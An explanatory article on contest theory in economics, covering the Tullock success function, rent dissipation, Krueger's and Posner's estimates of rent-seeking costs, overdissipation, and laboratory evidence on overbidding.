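# Tullock contests, the welfare cost of conflict, and models of disputes between groups

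## Contests and the Tullock success function

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to win something and the losers do not get their spending back. Examples include two firms lobbying for the same monopoly licence, two countries arming over a border province, and two heirs hiring lawyers to fight over a house. Economists study contests to work out how much rivals will spend and how much of that spending is a loss to society. The American economist Gordon Tullock began the modern theory in 1967 with *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, and his 1980 paper *Efficient Rent Seeking* introduced the formula that most later models use.

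Textbook economics mostly takes ownership as settled and studies how people trade. Corchón's 2007 survey, *The theory of contests*, distinguishes contests as situations in which people fight over ownership itself. *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge textbook, puts wars, elections, lawsuits, patent races, football cups and even standing on the right street corner to get a taxi under one definition.

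### The parts of a contest

A model of a contest starts with a prize, written V, which is whatever the contestants are competing for. Each contestant then chooses an effort, written x: the resources it spends on winning and cannot recover. Effort might be lawyers' fees, soldiers or a lobbyist's working hours, but the models measure it in the same units as the prize, so that one can be subtracted from the other. A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. More effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others'. Each contestant tries to make its payoff as large as possible:

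payoff = (chance of winning) × V − effort

This assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50 per cent chance of 100 exactly as much as 50 in hand.

Each contestant's best effort depends on what it expects the others to do. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts from which no contestant gains by changing its own effort alone.

### The ratio form

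In Tullock's success function only the ratio of efforts matters. With two contestants, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

and side 2 wins the rest of the time. With n contestants, the chance of contestant i is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The ratio form, also called the Tullock form, usually gives everyone an equal chance if nobody makes any effort. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions* (2012), point out that Friedman had already used it in 1958 to model competing advertisers. The easiest case is r = 1, where effort works like buying lottery tickets, a comparison Hillman and Long make in *Rent Seeking* (2017). A side that holds 30 of the 40 tickets has a three-in-four chance of winning.

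The number p can also be a share, so that side 1 might get three-quarters of the prize for certain instead of a three-quarters chance of the whole prize. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, allows either interpretation. A lawsuit over a title of nobility fits the chance reading, since one party gets the title and the other gets nothing. A fight over farm subsidies fits the share reading, if farmers want the maximum, taxpayers want zero and the policy ends up somewhere between. A risk-neutral contestant values both versions equally, at 75 when the prize is 100. The difference matters to risk-averse contestants, as Hillman and Long note, and it can also matter in long contests where someone might go bankrupt before the end.

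The exponent r, which Hirshleifer writes as m, is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose side 2's effort stays fixed at 100, as in Hirshleifer's illustration. Side 1's chance of winning is then as follows.

| Side 1's effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 59% | 67% | 89% |

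A side that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of winning of about 1.4 to 1 when r = 0.5, but 8 to 1 when r = 3. As r falls towards zero, the odds become even regardless of how much each side spends. The side that spends more becomes certain to win as r grows without limit.

Decisiveness also changes the shape of the curve linking effort to the chance of winning. With r at 1 or below, each extra unit of effort adds less to that chance than the one before. With r above 1, the curve starts flat, steepens and then flattens again. Hirshleifer calculates that it is steepest where the chance of winning equals (r − 1)/2r. For r = 3 that is one third, which side 1 reaches with an effort of about 79 when side 2's effort is 100.

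### Two equal sides

Now take r = 1 and two sides that value the prize equally. Side 1's payoff is

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Side 1 should keep adding effort as long as one more unit raises its expected winnings by more than one unit. Its chance of winning rises at the rate x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², so it should stop where

V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1

The left-hand side falls as x₁ grows, so this really is the best point and not the worst. Solving for x₁ gives side 1's best reply to any positive effort by side 2:

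x₁ = √(V·x₂) − x₂

(or zero, if side 2 spends V or more). Side 2 faces the mirror image, V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Both conditions can hold at once only if x₁ = x₂. Writing x for this common effort turns the condition into V/(4x) = 1, and so

x = V/4

With a prize of 100, each side spends 25. Each still wins half the time, as it would if neither had spent anything, and has a payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. Neither side can do better by changing how much it spends. Against a rival who spends 25, for example, spending 10 gives a payoff of about 18.6 and spending 40 gives about 21.5.

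The best reply rises and then falls as the rival's effort grows, because a weak rival takes little effort to beat and a very strong one is not worth fighting. With the same prize of 100, the best reply is 21 against an effort of 9, 25 against 25, 21 against 49, and zero against 100.

Together, the two sides have spent 50 to win a prize of 100. Economists call the total effort of all contestants rent dissipation, and usually give it as a fraction of the prize, which here is one half. The fraction rises with the number of contestants, N. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik 2026) gives it as (N − 1)/N for the classic Tullock contest. The term comes from the contests Tullock had in mind, in which rivals compete for a rent, a gain above what a resource would earn elsewhere, such as the profit from a monopoly licence. They dissipate the rent by spending resources to get it. Hillman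 and Long turn to contest models for guidance on the size of the loss, in large part because outsiders can seldom observe this spending and winners tend to attribute their success to competence.

### Why neither side spends less

Both sides would be better off if each spent 10. Their chances would stay at one half and each payoff would rise from 25 to 40. But the best reply to a rival who spends 10 is to spend about 21.6, which raises the chance of winning to 68 per cent and the payoff to about 46.8. The side that kept to 10 would then have a payoff of only about 21.6, less than in equilibrium. Spending nothing is even less stable. If both sides spent zero, they would have equal chances, but either could win the whole 100 by spending one penny.

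One side's gain in probability is the other side's loss. At the equilibrium, a small extra effort by side 1 brings it just enough expected prize to cover the cost, and takes the same amount of expected prize away from side 2. Together, the two sides bear the cost of that effort and gain nothing. Each side considers its own gain and ignores its rival's loss. A pact to hold back would help both, but only if somebody could enforce it. Corchón concludes more generally that equal rivals would all gain from a ban on the contest, since each expends effort only to keep the chance it would have had anyway.

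### When one side wants the prize more

Rivals often do not want the prize equally badly. Let side 1 value it at V₁ and side 2 at V₂, and write E for total effort. With r = 1 again, the two conditions become V₁·x₂/E² = 1 and V₂·x₁/E² = 1, so that x₁ = E²/V₂ and x₂ = E²/V₁. Adding these together gives E = V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂), and putting that back gives the efforts:

x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

x₂ = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)²

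The two sides' efforts are proportional to their valuations, and side 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). If the valuations are 100 and 50, side 1 spends 22.2, side 2 spends 11.1, and side 1 wins two times in three. If both valued the prize at 100, each would spend 25. Side 1 spends slightly less than that against a rival with a valuation of 50 because the rival spends less.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows how spending changes with the gap between the contestants' valuations. Raising the underdog's valuation makes both sides spend more, while raising the favourite's makes the favourite spend more and the underdog less. At valuations of 200 and 50, the favourite spends 32 and the underdog 8. The same formulas apply when rivals have different effort costs. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives each contestant both a valuation and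 a cost per unit of effort, and in equilibrium only the ratio of the two matters, so doubling a contestant's unit cost has the same effect on effort as halving their valuation.

Corchón calculates that a side prefers the contest to a free coin toss when it values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as much as its rival does.

Unequal valuations also cause a loss, however, because the side that values the prize less sometimes wins it. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, therefore add total effort to the chance that the lower-valuing side wins multiplied by the difference in valuations. With valuations of 100 and 50, the effort is 33.3 and the expected misallocation is a third of 50, or 16.7. The total loss of 50 is the same as when both sides value the prize at 100, even though effort is a third lower.

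*Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations* (1998) argues that a contest can become more efficient even as total effort rises. Suppose side 1 values the prize at 100 and side 2's valuation rises from 75 to 100. Total effort rises from about 43 to 50, but the full social cost falls from about 54 to 50 because it no longer matters who wins.

Resale can lower or raise the social cost of a contest. If a low-valuing winner can sell the prize to the loser, the prize ends up with the side that values it more, but the prospect of a sale also gives the low-valuing side more to fight for. Corchón works through a version in which the buyer pays a price midway between the two valuations. By his formulas, when resale is certain, it cuts the social cost from 50 to 37.5 if the valuations are 100 and 50, but raises it from about 17 to 27.5 if they are 100 and 10.

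### When effort is waste

So far all effort has counted as a loss. It is a loss to the contestants, but society loses only to the extent that the resources could have done something useful elsewhere and do nothing useful in the contest. A lobbyist who spends a year arguing that one firm rather than another should have a monopoly probably meets both conditions. A bribe doesn't directly waste resources, and Corchón treats it as a transfer because the official gains what the firm loses. But bribes can cause waste indirectly. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies in which lower officials pass part of their bribes up to their superiors, and people compete for the income at each level.

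Other contests produce something that people want. Firms that race for a patent do research, which may be valuable even though only one of them gets the patent. In Corchón's view, a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight for a monopoly right but might well subsidise a research contest. More effort can be beneficial in a research contest, and an organiser may choose rules that encourage it.

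Much effort falls between these cases. Students who work hard to look better than other students are partly spending effort on rank, but Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that education also builds skills. Corchón mentions a case in which useless effort does some good because it draws resources out of an industry that was harming everyone else. Each side spends 25 in equilibrium in all of these examples, so we cannot tell from the amount spent how much of it is wasted.

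### Where the later cases come from

Tullock's 1967 paper is the starting point for the analysis of tariffs, monopolies and theft, and his 1980 paper is the starting point for contests in which many players seek a prize by lottery. Hirshleifer extended the same idea beyond rents to wars, strikes, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings. His 1989 paper proposed the main alternative to the ratio form, the difference form, in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between efforts. In related work, he let the value of the prize depend on what the two sides produce when they are not fighting. Later economists applied success functions to legal bills and then to groups. Esteban and Ray studied conflict between ethnic groups, others estimated the effects of alliances and enmities in the Second Congo War, and Allmis modelled ideological factions that choose their allies and disputes as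 well as their effort.

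## The cost of fighting over tariffs, monopolies and stolen goods

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm done by monopolies and tariffs, and their estimates were tiny. Arnold Harberger's 1954 study put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 per cent of national product. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reproduces a list of such estimates, most of them below 0.2 per cent. The highest, an upper limit for British tariffs, is 1 per cent. Tullock opened his 1967 paper with a warning from the economist Robert Mundell that unless somebody re-examined the tools behind these studies, people would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important". Tullock argued that the studies had left out most of the cost.

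### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose a product costs 20 a unit to make and buyers want 100 − P units at price P. Competition pushes the price down to 20, and people buy 80 units. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 60 and selling 40 units.

The buyers of those 40 units pay 40 more for each one than before, so the monopolist receives an extra 1,600, which appears as a rectangle on a graph of price against quantity. Another 40 units are no longer made, although each would have cost only 20 to make and buyers valued them at between 20 and 60. The lost value is almost 40 on the first of these units and falls to nothing on the last, so it forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. Nobody receives that 800. Economists call this kind of loss deadweight loss, and Harberger set out to measure it.

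The triangle is much smaller when a cartel can raise the price only a little, because both its height and its width shrink.

| Price | Units sold | Rectangle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 76 | 304 | 8 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

Economists conventionally counted only the last column as a loss to society. They treated the rectangle as a transfer that made buyers poorer and the monopolist richer by the same amount, and they had no particular reason to favor either side.

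Tullock replied that a firm has to spend money to get a monopoly. In an example from his 2003 account, a firm spends $99 on driving out its rivals and then collects a monopoly profit of $100, so it gains only $1. If the $99 went on work that produced nothing else of value, most of the rectangle of monopoly profit is a loss too. The example also explains why monopolists' recorded profits looked so modest. Harvey Leibenstein had suggested that firms sheltered from competition let their costs rise. Tullock doubted this, because owners can spend whatever the firm saves.

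Some producers spend money to get a tariff, and the people it would hurt spend money to stop it. Findlay and Wellisz point out that both sides use up scarce resources. According to *Gordon Tullock*, a short online biography from Econlib, the argument fits government favours better than private attempts to corner a market, which often end up increasing competition.

### Burglars, locks and police

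Tullock compared fighting over tariffs and monopolies to theft. A referee advised him to cut the comparison, and three journals rejected the paper before a fourth accepted it and added "Theft" to the title.

If a burglar steals a television worth $500 to both him and its owner, the owner loses $500 and the burglar gains $500. Tullock wrote in his 1967 paper that "theft itself is a pure transfer, and has no welfare cost" (quoted in Makovi 2015, *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*). The welfare cost comes from the possibility of theft. Burglars spend time stealing and buy crowbars, householders buy locks even if no burglar ever comes, and towns pay for police. Much of the effort on each side cancels effort on the other, and none of it produces more televisions.

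The value of stolen goods gives a rough estimate of the burglars' part of this cost. In an example on Econlib, people give up washing dishes for theft until the next person would do about equally well at either. The last person to switch spends time and effort worth as much as what he steals, so he has no net gain to offset the victim's loss. Cowen and Tabarrok make the same point in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*. The victim loses goods worth C, the thief gains them, and the thief uses up resources worth L, so the social cost is C − C + L = L. If anyone can become a thief and all thieves are equally good at it, L equals C. Spending on locks and police adds to the total.

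### Krueger's and Posner's estimates

This let economists estimate spending they could not see, by working out how much a rent was worth and assuming that competition for it used up the whole amount.

Anne Krueger's 1974 paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, gave rent seeking its name and described several ways to compete for import licences. She had apparently not seen Tullock's paper. Where officials gave licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need. Where every applicant got an equal share, too many small importers entered the business. Where officials used their own judgement, businessmen travelled to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes.

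In Krueger's model, people leave farming to compete for import licences until the average person in the import trade, with or without a licence, earns only a farm wage. If the equivalent of 1,000 people are competing for licences and the farm wage is 50, the rents must total 50,000. That is roughly the value of the food those people would have grown, though Krueger acknowledges that it is a little too high if each extra farm worker adds less than the one before. This loss comes on top of the ordinary deadweight-loss triangle, so a quota does more harm than a tariff that lets in the same quantity of goods. Krueger concludes that giving all the licences to one importer would generally leave the country with a higher income than letting many compete for them.

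Krueger estimated rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income, with import licences making up 10.3 billion. A government committee had reported that licences were worth 100 to 500 per cent of their face value, but Krueger cautiously used 75 per cent of the value of imports. For Turkey in 1968, she had prices for about a tenth of all imports. These goods cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup on the cost after duties and charges left about 1,404 million as the value of the licences, over two and a half times the border price. Imports were about 6 per cent of national income, so at that ratio the rents came to about 15 per cent of national income.

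Richard Posner, a law professor at Chicago, applied the same assumption to the United States in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), a draft of his 1975 article. He imagines ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each spends $100,000, so together they spend the full $1 million.

Posner first tried adding the rectangle to Harberger's figures. Harberger estimated that monopolists raised prices by about 6 per cent, which makes the triangle about 3 per cent of the rectangle. Posner read Harberger's upper limit for the triangle as 0.1 per cent of national product, which implies a rectangle of 3.3 per cent. He did not trust this result, because Harberger had used high profits to find the monopolies and estimate their prices, and a firm that has spent its rent on getting the monopoly should not have unusually high profits.

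Posner used studies of how far regulation had raised prices in six industries, including trucking, oil and medicine. The draft puts the cost at an average of 20.4 per cent of revenue. Posner assumed that industries with such regulation produced about 17 per cent of national product and that half of this output came from markets like the six. This gave a cost of 1.7 per cent of national product. For manufacturing and mining, where cartels were illegal, his figure was 0.6 per cent.

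The draft's figure for regulation looks too low by its own definitions. According to the draft, regulation raises air fares by 66 per cent, so the overcharge (the rectangle) is 40 per cent of revenue. Adding a triangle half that size should bring the total to 60 per cent. The draft gives 20 per cent, apparently because its formula subtracts the triangle. Adding it instead would roughly double the estimate for regulation and barely change the one for manufacturing. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, gives Posner's 1975 estimate as up to 3 per cent.

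### Do people really spend the whole rent?

Krueger and Posner measured what people might have been willing to spend. Krueger thought it difficult, if not impossible, to observe how fiercely people competed. Two equal rivals in a Tullock contest with r = 1 would together spend only half the value of the prize, so the assumption that competitors spend its full value needs some defence.

Tollison leaves bribes out of the cost of rent seeking because they are transfers. But Krueger and Posner both point out that competition for jobs that attract bribes can be wasteful. In Krueger's account, people stay in education to qualify for such jobs, or remain unemployed while they try to get one. This waste need not be as large as the bribes.

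Posner himself describes a case in which the cost of fighting would be smaller. When unions reserve places for members' sons, outsiders have little reason to spend anything on getting in.

Some of the spending also buys something useful. When regulators kept air fares high, airlines competed by improving service until their costs rose to meet the fare. Passengers benefited, though by less than the improvements cost, and Posner accepts that not all of the amount he estimated for airlines was waste.

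The cost of theft as a whole can exceed the value of what thieves steal. Tullock argued in 1989 that the cost was twice the usual figure, because society loses both the resources that a thief uses and the plumbing that he could have done instead. Cowen and Tabarrok show that this counts the same time twice. Suppose a thief who steals 30,000 a year becomes a plumber and earns 30,000. His victims keep their 30,000, his customers pay 30,000 for work worth 30,000 to them, and he is no better or worse off, so the gain is 30,000, not 60,000. But if thieves became plumbers in large numbers, the price of plumbing would fall and customers would gain too, because they would get work worth more than they paid for it.

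### The missing lobbyists

Tullock noticed that people seemed to spend much less on seeking rents than his theory suggested. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) discusses two explanations he gave.

One explanation for low spending on lobbying is that politicians in a democracy have to hide their favours. Voters would object to a large pay rise for bus drivers, so a city might run unprofitable routes and hire more drivers instead. Some of the money is wasted on running near-empty buses, so the drivers gain less than taxpayers pay and have less to lobby for.

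The other is free riding, which means spending less because an ally's effort also helps you. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people lobby for opposite versions of a law, and winning is worth 100 to each member of the winning side. Each group has 100,000 at stake, but each member weighs a contribution only against his or her own 100. In Hillman and Ursprung's model, the two groups together spend 50, and they would spend the same if each had a million members. Real interest groups can do better by rewarding members who contribute, but a group's spending may still be a very poor guide to what it stands to gain.

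Posner's alternative explanation is that most of the spending is hard to see, because it goes into failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications for bank charters. Krueger's idle factories would not appear in a count of lobbying expenses either. Hillman and Ursprung note that governments have little incentive to collect better data. Researchers have relied instead on indirect signs such as the number of lawyers, or of fashionable restaurants and golf courses in capital cities.

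Krueger's and Posner's method overstates the loss if free riding keeps spending down, but it may be about right if the spending is merely hidden. Hillman and Ursprung expect the full-spending assumption to work better in autocracies, where individuals seek favours directly from a ruler, than in democracies, where groups do most of the lobbying.

### Whose loss is it?

Makovi objects to calling any of this spending a loss to society. He argues that only individuals gain or lose, and that some of them, such as lobbyists and locksmiths, gain from the work. Tullock had claimed that no one benefits when a government spends its tax revenue on tunnels that go nowhere. Makovi answers that the construction workers do. Ricketts, Pasour and DiLorenzo had made similar objections in the 1980s.

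Cowen and Tabarrok's calculation suggests a reply. A lobbyist who could earn the same salary elsewhere gains little from lobbying, but whatever he would have produced elsewhere never gets made. Similarly, workers who dig a useless tunnel could have dug a useful one. Still, adding up one person's gains and another's losses requires a judgement about how to weigh them, and Makovi is right that Tullock took the standard method for granted. Makovi accepts the other half of the argument, that people will spend resources to win transfers.

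### Larger estimates

Later estimates were much higher. In *Rent Seeking in India*, Mohammad and Whalley (1984) put the cost at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product, using data for 1980–81. They included controls on capital, labour and goods markets as well as trade, and again assumed that the cost equalled the rents. In 1978, Cowling and Mueller obtained high estimates for Britain and the United States by treating firms' advertising as rent seeking, which Littlechild disputed.

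In 1992, Laband and Sophocleus tried to add up actual spending. By Tollison's account, they counted locks, insurance, police and the military, and concluded that such costs consumed almost half of American national product in 1985. Their method avoids assuming that people spend the whole rent, but it treats every lock as waste. Tollison objects that, in a world with burglars, a lock protects property and so makes it more productive. The money is wasted only to the extent that a feasible reform would let people do without the lock and put the resources to better use. He suspects that such reforms would save little, because the people who live off rents would spend money to resist them.

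## How much is spent on a prize awarded by lottery

Krueger and Posner assumed that people competing for a rent would together spend as much as it was worth. Tullock examined that assumption in his 1980 paper *Efficient Rent Seeking* by asking how much each person would spend if they chose the best amount for themselves. Rent seeking is "efficient" in his sense when total spending equals the value of the prize. He found that total spending was usually less than the prize's value, but in some cases seemed to be more.

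In a follow-up paper reprinted in *The Rent-Seeking Society* (Tullock 2005), Tullock describes the contest as a raffle with the winning ticket drawn from a hat. The description also works when r is not 1, if spending x buys xʳ tickets. With r = 2, a player who spends 10 gets 100 tickets and one who spends 20 gets 400, so tickets are cheaper for big spenders. With r = 0.5, a player has to spend four times as much to get twice as many tickets.

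### Total spending by equal players

Suppose n players all value the prize at V. Player 1's payoff is

V·x₁ʳ/S − x₁, where S = x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ

As with two players, the best effort is where one more unit adds exactly 1 to expected winnings:

V·r·x₁ʳ⁻¹·(S − x₁ʳ)/S² = 1

If everyone spends the same amount x, then S = n·xʳ and the left-hand side simplifies to V·r·(n − 1)/(n²·x). Each player's effort is therefore

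x = r(n − 1)V/n²

and the n players together spend

r(n − 1)V/n

With two players and r = 1, this gives the familiar V/4 each. For a prize of 100, the formula gives these totals:

| r | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 33.3 | 45 |
| 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 100 | 135* |
| 2 | 100 | 133.3* | 180* |
| 3 | 150* | 200* | 270* |

Going from two players to ten at r = 1 cuts each player's spending from 25 to 9 but raises the total from 50 to 90. Doubling r doubles the total, because when all players spend the same amount, an extra unit of spending then raises a player's chance of winning by twice as much. The asterisks mark totals larger than the prize.

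### Where the formula breaks down

Tullock took the large totals seriously. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1999) quotes his later remark that "I astonished myself". He also recalled that the *Journal of Political Economy* had rejected his paper on the grounds that a competitive market could not possibly produce such results.

The journal's objection was reasonable. The calculation finds a level of spending that a player cannot improve on with a small change, but it does not check whether spending nothing would be better. With two players and r = 3, each spends 75 and wins 100 half the time, for an average loss of 25 that either could avoid by spending nothing.

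Each player's payoff under the formula is V/n − r(n − 1)V/n², which is negative once r is above n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. Total spending reaches V at the same limit, so none of the totals with an asterisk describes an equilibrium. In some of these cases, the formula gives an effort at which a player's payoff is a local minimum. With ten players and r = 2, for example, each spends 18 and expects to lose 8, but a player who spent either 16 or 20 instead would lose slightly less.

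It isn't stable for everyone to spend nothing either, since a single penny would then win the whole prize. With r = 3, a rival who spends two pennies against one wins eight times out of nine, and spending starts to climb again. With two players and r above 2, no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. Tullock went on defending his paradox against proposed solutions in short papers with titles such as "Back to the Bog" and "Another Part of the Swamp".

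With three players and r = 2, two can spend 50 each while the third spends nothing. The two who spend break even, and the third would lose money by spending any amount. Total spending is then 100, not the 133.3 in the table.

### Choosing an effort at random

When no fixed efforts are stable, there can still be an equilibrium in which players pick their efforts at random with specific odds. Baye and colleagues showed earlier that two players with r above 2 have such an equilibrium. Average total spending equals the prize if they can choose any amount, and can fall somewhat short of it if they must bid in fixed steps.

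In equilibrium, the players' average total spending can't exceed the value of the prize, V. Their average payoffs add up to at most V minus that spending, so if the spending were above V, at least one player would lose money on average. That player would do better to spend nothing, which guarantees no loss.

The odds are easiest to work out when r is so large that the highest spender always wins. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show that n equal players then choose their efforts so that the chance of any one of them spending x or less is

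(x/V)^(1/(n − 1))

With two players and a prize of 100, each player is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100, and so spends 50 on average. A player who spends 30 beats the other 30 per cent of the time, which gives expected winnings of 30 and an average payoff of zero. A player who spends 80 wins 80 per cent of the time and also has an average payoff of zero. Since every amount does equally well, neither player would gain by choosing amounts with different probabilities.

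With more players, each spends less on average, and spending becomes very uneven. With ten players, each spends less than 0.20 half the time, but occasional large bids raise the average to 10, so the average total is still 100. Hillman and Samet get this result for any number of players. It also holds if some stay out, as long as at least two take part. This gives some support to Krueger and Posner's assumption when only a few firms compete for a licence. But the result requires that the highest spender wins, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a contest works that way.

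Total spending in a single contest can still exceed the prize. Suppose the highest spender wins a prize of 100, and two players spend 70 and 60. The winner gains 30, the loser loses 60, and together they have spent 130. Baye and colleagues calculate that under this rule, total spending exceeds the prize half the time with two players and 44 per cent of the time with a very large number of players. Tullock was therefore right that sensible people can end up spending more than the prize is worth, but wrong to think they would do so on average.

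### Free entry and risk aversion

Now suppose the number of players is not fixed, and anyone can join a lottery with r = 1 and a prize of 100 by paying an entry cost of 4 before buying any tickets. With n players, each has an expected payoff of 100/n² before the entry cost, so with five players each just breaks even. Together they spend 80 on tickets and 20 on entry, which equals the whole prize. In *Free Entry and Efficient Rent Seeking*, Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985) have people decide at random whether to enter, with a probability that makes the expected gain from entering zero, so total spending equals the prize on average.

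Free entry doesn't always drive total spending up to the value of the prize. With r = 0.5 and no entry cost, total spending never exceeds half the value of the prize, however many people join. Small spenders get the highest chance of winning per unit spent in such a contest, so they keep some of the gain.

Hillman and Samet mention that spending can also fall short because a minimum bid keeps some people out or because players are risk-averse. In a two-player lottery for 100, a player who spends 25 ends up either 75 ahead or 25 behind, and someone who dislikes gambling will usually prefer to spend less.

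### Spending in the laboratory

In 1989 Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first laboratory test of a Tullock lottery. Subjects competed for $8 in pairs that changed from period to period. With r = 1, the predicted spending was $2 per player, or 50 per cent of the prize per pair. Players spent an average of $2.24, which brought each pair's average to 56 per cent.

Millner and Pratt also tried r = 3, for which Tullock's formula gives spending of $6 each, or $12 in total for an $8 prize. Subjects spent $3.34 on average. Tullock, commenting on experiments with MBA students who had not overspent in this case, concluded that "these people do not understand the game". The students may have understood it better than he did, because players who randomise in the way Baye and colleagues describe spend only about $4 each on average. That is also much closer to what Millner and Pratt observed.

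Later experimenters mostly used r = 1, and many found far more spending than Millner and Pratt had. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta 2013) surveys 30 studies, 28 of which found significant overbidding, meaning spending above the equilibrium amount. Among those 28, the excess ranged from 10 to 256 per cent. The median rate of overbidding was 72 per cent.

Whether overbidding by 72 per cent takes total spending above the value of the prize depends on the number of players. For a prize of 100, the equilibrium total is 50 with two players and 75 with four, so overbidding at that rate would raise the totals to 86 and 129. In several of the studies, subjects lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by bidding nothing.

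Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy that varied the number of players. They found overbidding of 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. For a prize of 100, these rates imply the following efforts.

| Players | Predicted effort each | Actual effort each | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 30.2 | 121 |
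| 9 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 293 |

Subjects barely changed their spending as the number of rivals grew, although the theory predicts a sharp cut. Still, the theory often gets the direction of a change right even when it gets the amount wrong. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, finds that most of the theory's predictions about how effort responds to a change in the contest hold up.

### Mistakes

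Perhaps subjects misjudge how much to spend. Their expectations about their rivals' spending can't explain the averages in the table, because with r = 1 the best reply to any total that the others might spend is at most a quarter of the prize, and all three averages are higher than that.

Sheremeta tested for mistakes in a four-player contest with a prize of 120, where the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Some subjects had a budget of 60 and others had 40. Both budgets were large enough for the equilibrium effort, so the difference should not have mattered to a careful player. People choosing at random would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one. The actual averages were close to this, at 29.3 and 21.0, although Sheremeta cautions that a larger budget also makes subjects richer, and richer people may be willing to spend more.

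Mistakes also explain why overbidding grows with the number of players. The equilibrium effort falls as rivals join, but a confused person's guess doesn't. The two studies in the survey that found no significant overbidding both set a low cap on spending. In one, subjects competed for a prize of 72 and could spend no more than 20.

Mistakes are also not very costly in this game. With four players and a prize of 100, a player who doubles the equilibrium effort while the others stick to theirs lowers their own expected payoff from 6.25 to 2.5. A subject who does this and wins the 100 will probably not notice the mistake.

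If mistakes cause overbidding, practice should reduce it. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a comment also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed 39 averages from the same 30 studies. In their preferred model, overbidding is about 45 percentage points higher when people play only once than when they play repeatedly against changing opponents. Earlier analyses found no clear difference, and this one appears only when the model includes a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. The size of the effect is uncertain because they had data from just five countries and could not give more weight to the more precise studies.

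### A taste for winning

Some people may enjoy winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize of zero. They would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 per cent bid something anyway, and they tended to have spent more in the earlier rounds, though the correlation was only 0.31.

This is good evidence that money isn't the whole story. But a subject might bid for nothing because the experimenter has asked for a bid, or because of the same confusion that led to overbidding before. The arithmetic is awkward too. If winning is worth an extra w to each player, the equilibrium effort becomes

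(n − 1)(V + w)/n²

which is higher than before by the fraction w/V for any number of players. A fixed taste for winning would therefore produce the same rate of overbidding with nine players as with two. To match the results of Lim, Matros and Turocy, the thrill of winning would have to be worth 30 per cent of the prize against one rival and 230 per cent against eight. Beating eight people may well be more fun than beating one, but that is a lot more fun.

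### Coming out ahead of the others

Other subjects seem to care how their earnings compare with everyone else's. A player in a two-person lottery might count each dollar the rival gains as a loss of 50 cents. Winning a prize of 100 also keeps it from the rival, so the player acts as if it were worth 150. Two such players spend 37.5 each, 50 per cent more than players who care only about their own earnings. When Mago and colleagues fitted a model with both motives to their subjects' choices, 67 per cent behaved as if they wanted to earn more than the others and 51 per cent as if they valued winning itself. Subjects also spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents, perhaps because it is harder to be spiteful to someone they can see.

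Experiments that change the rules have not cleanly separated these motives from mistakes. Subjects spend less against a computer whose moves they know in advance, but they then have nobody to envy and also face an easier problem. In several experiments, overbidding fell when players received shares of the prize in proportion to their efforts. Sharing removes the pleasure of being the only winner, but it also removes the luck that makes it hard to learn from experience. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, cite an experiment in which subjects competing for shares still spent about 30 per cent too much.

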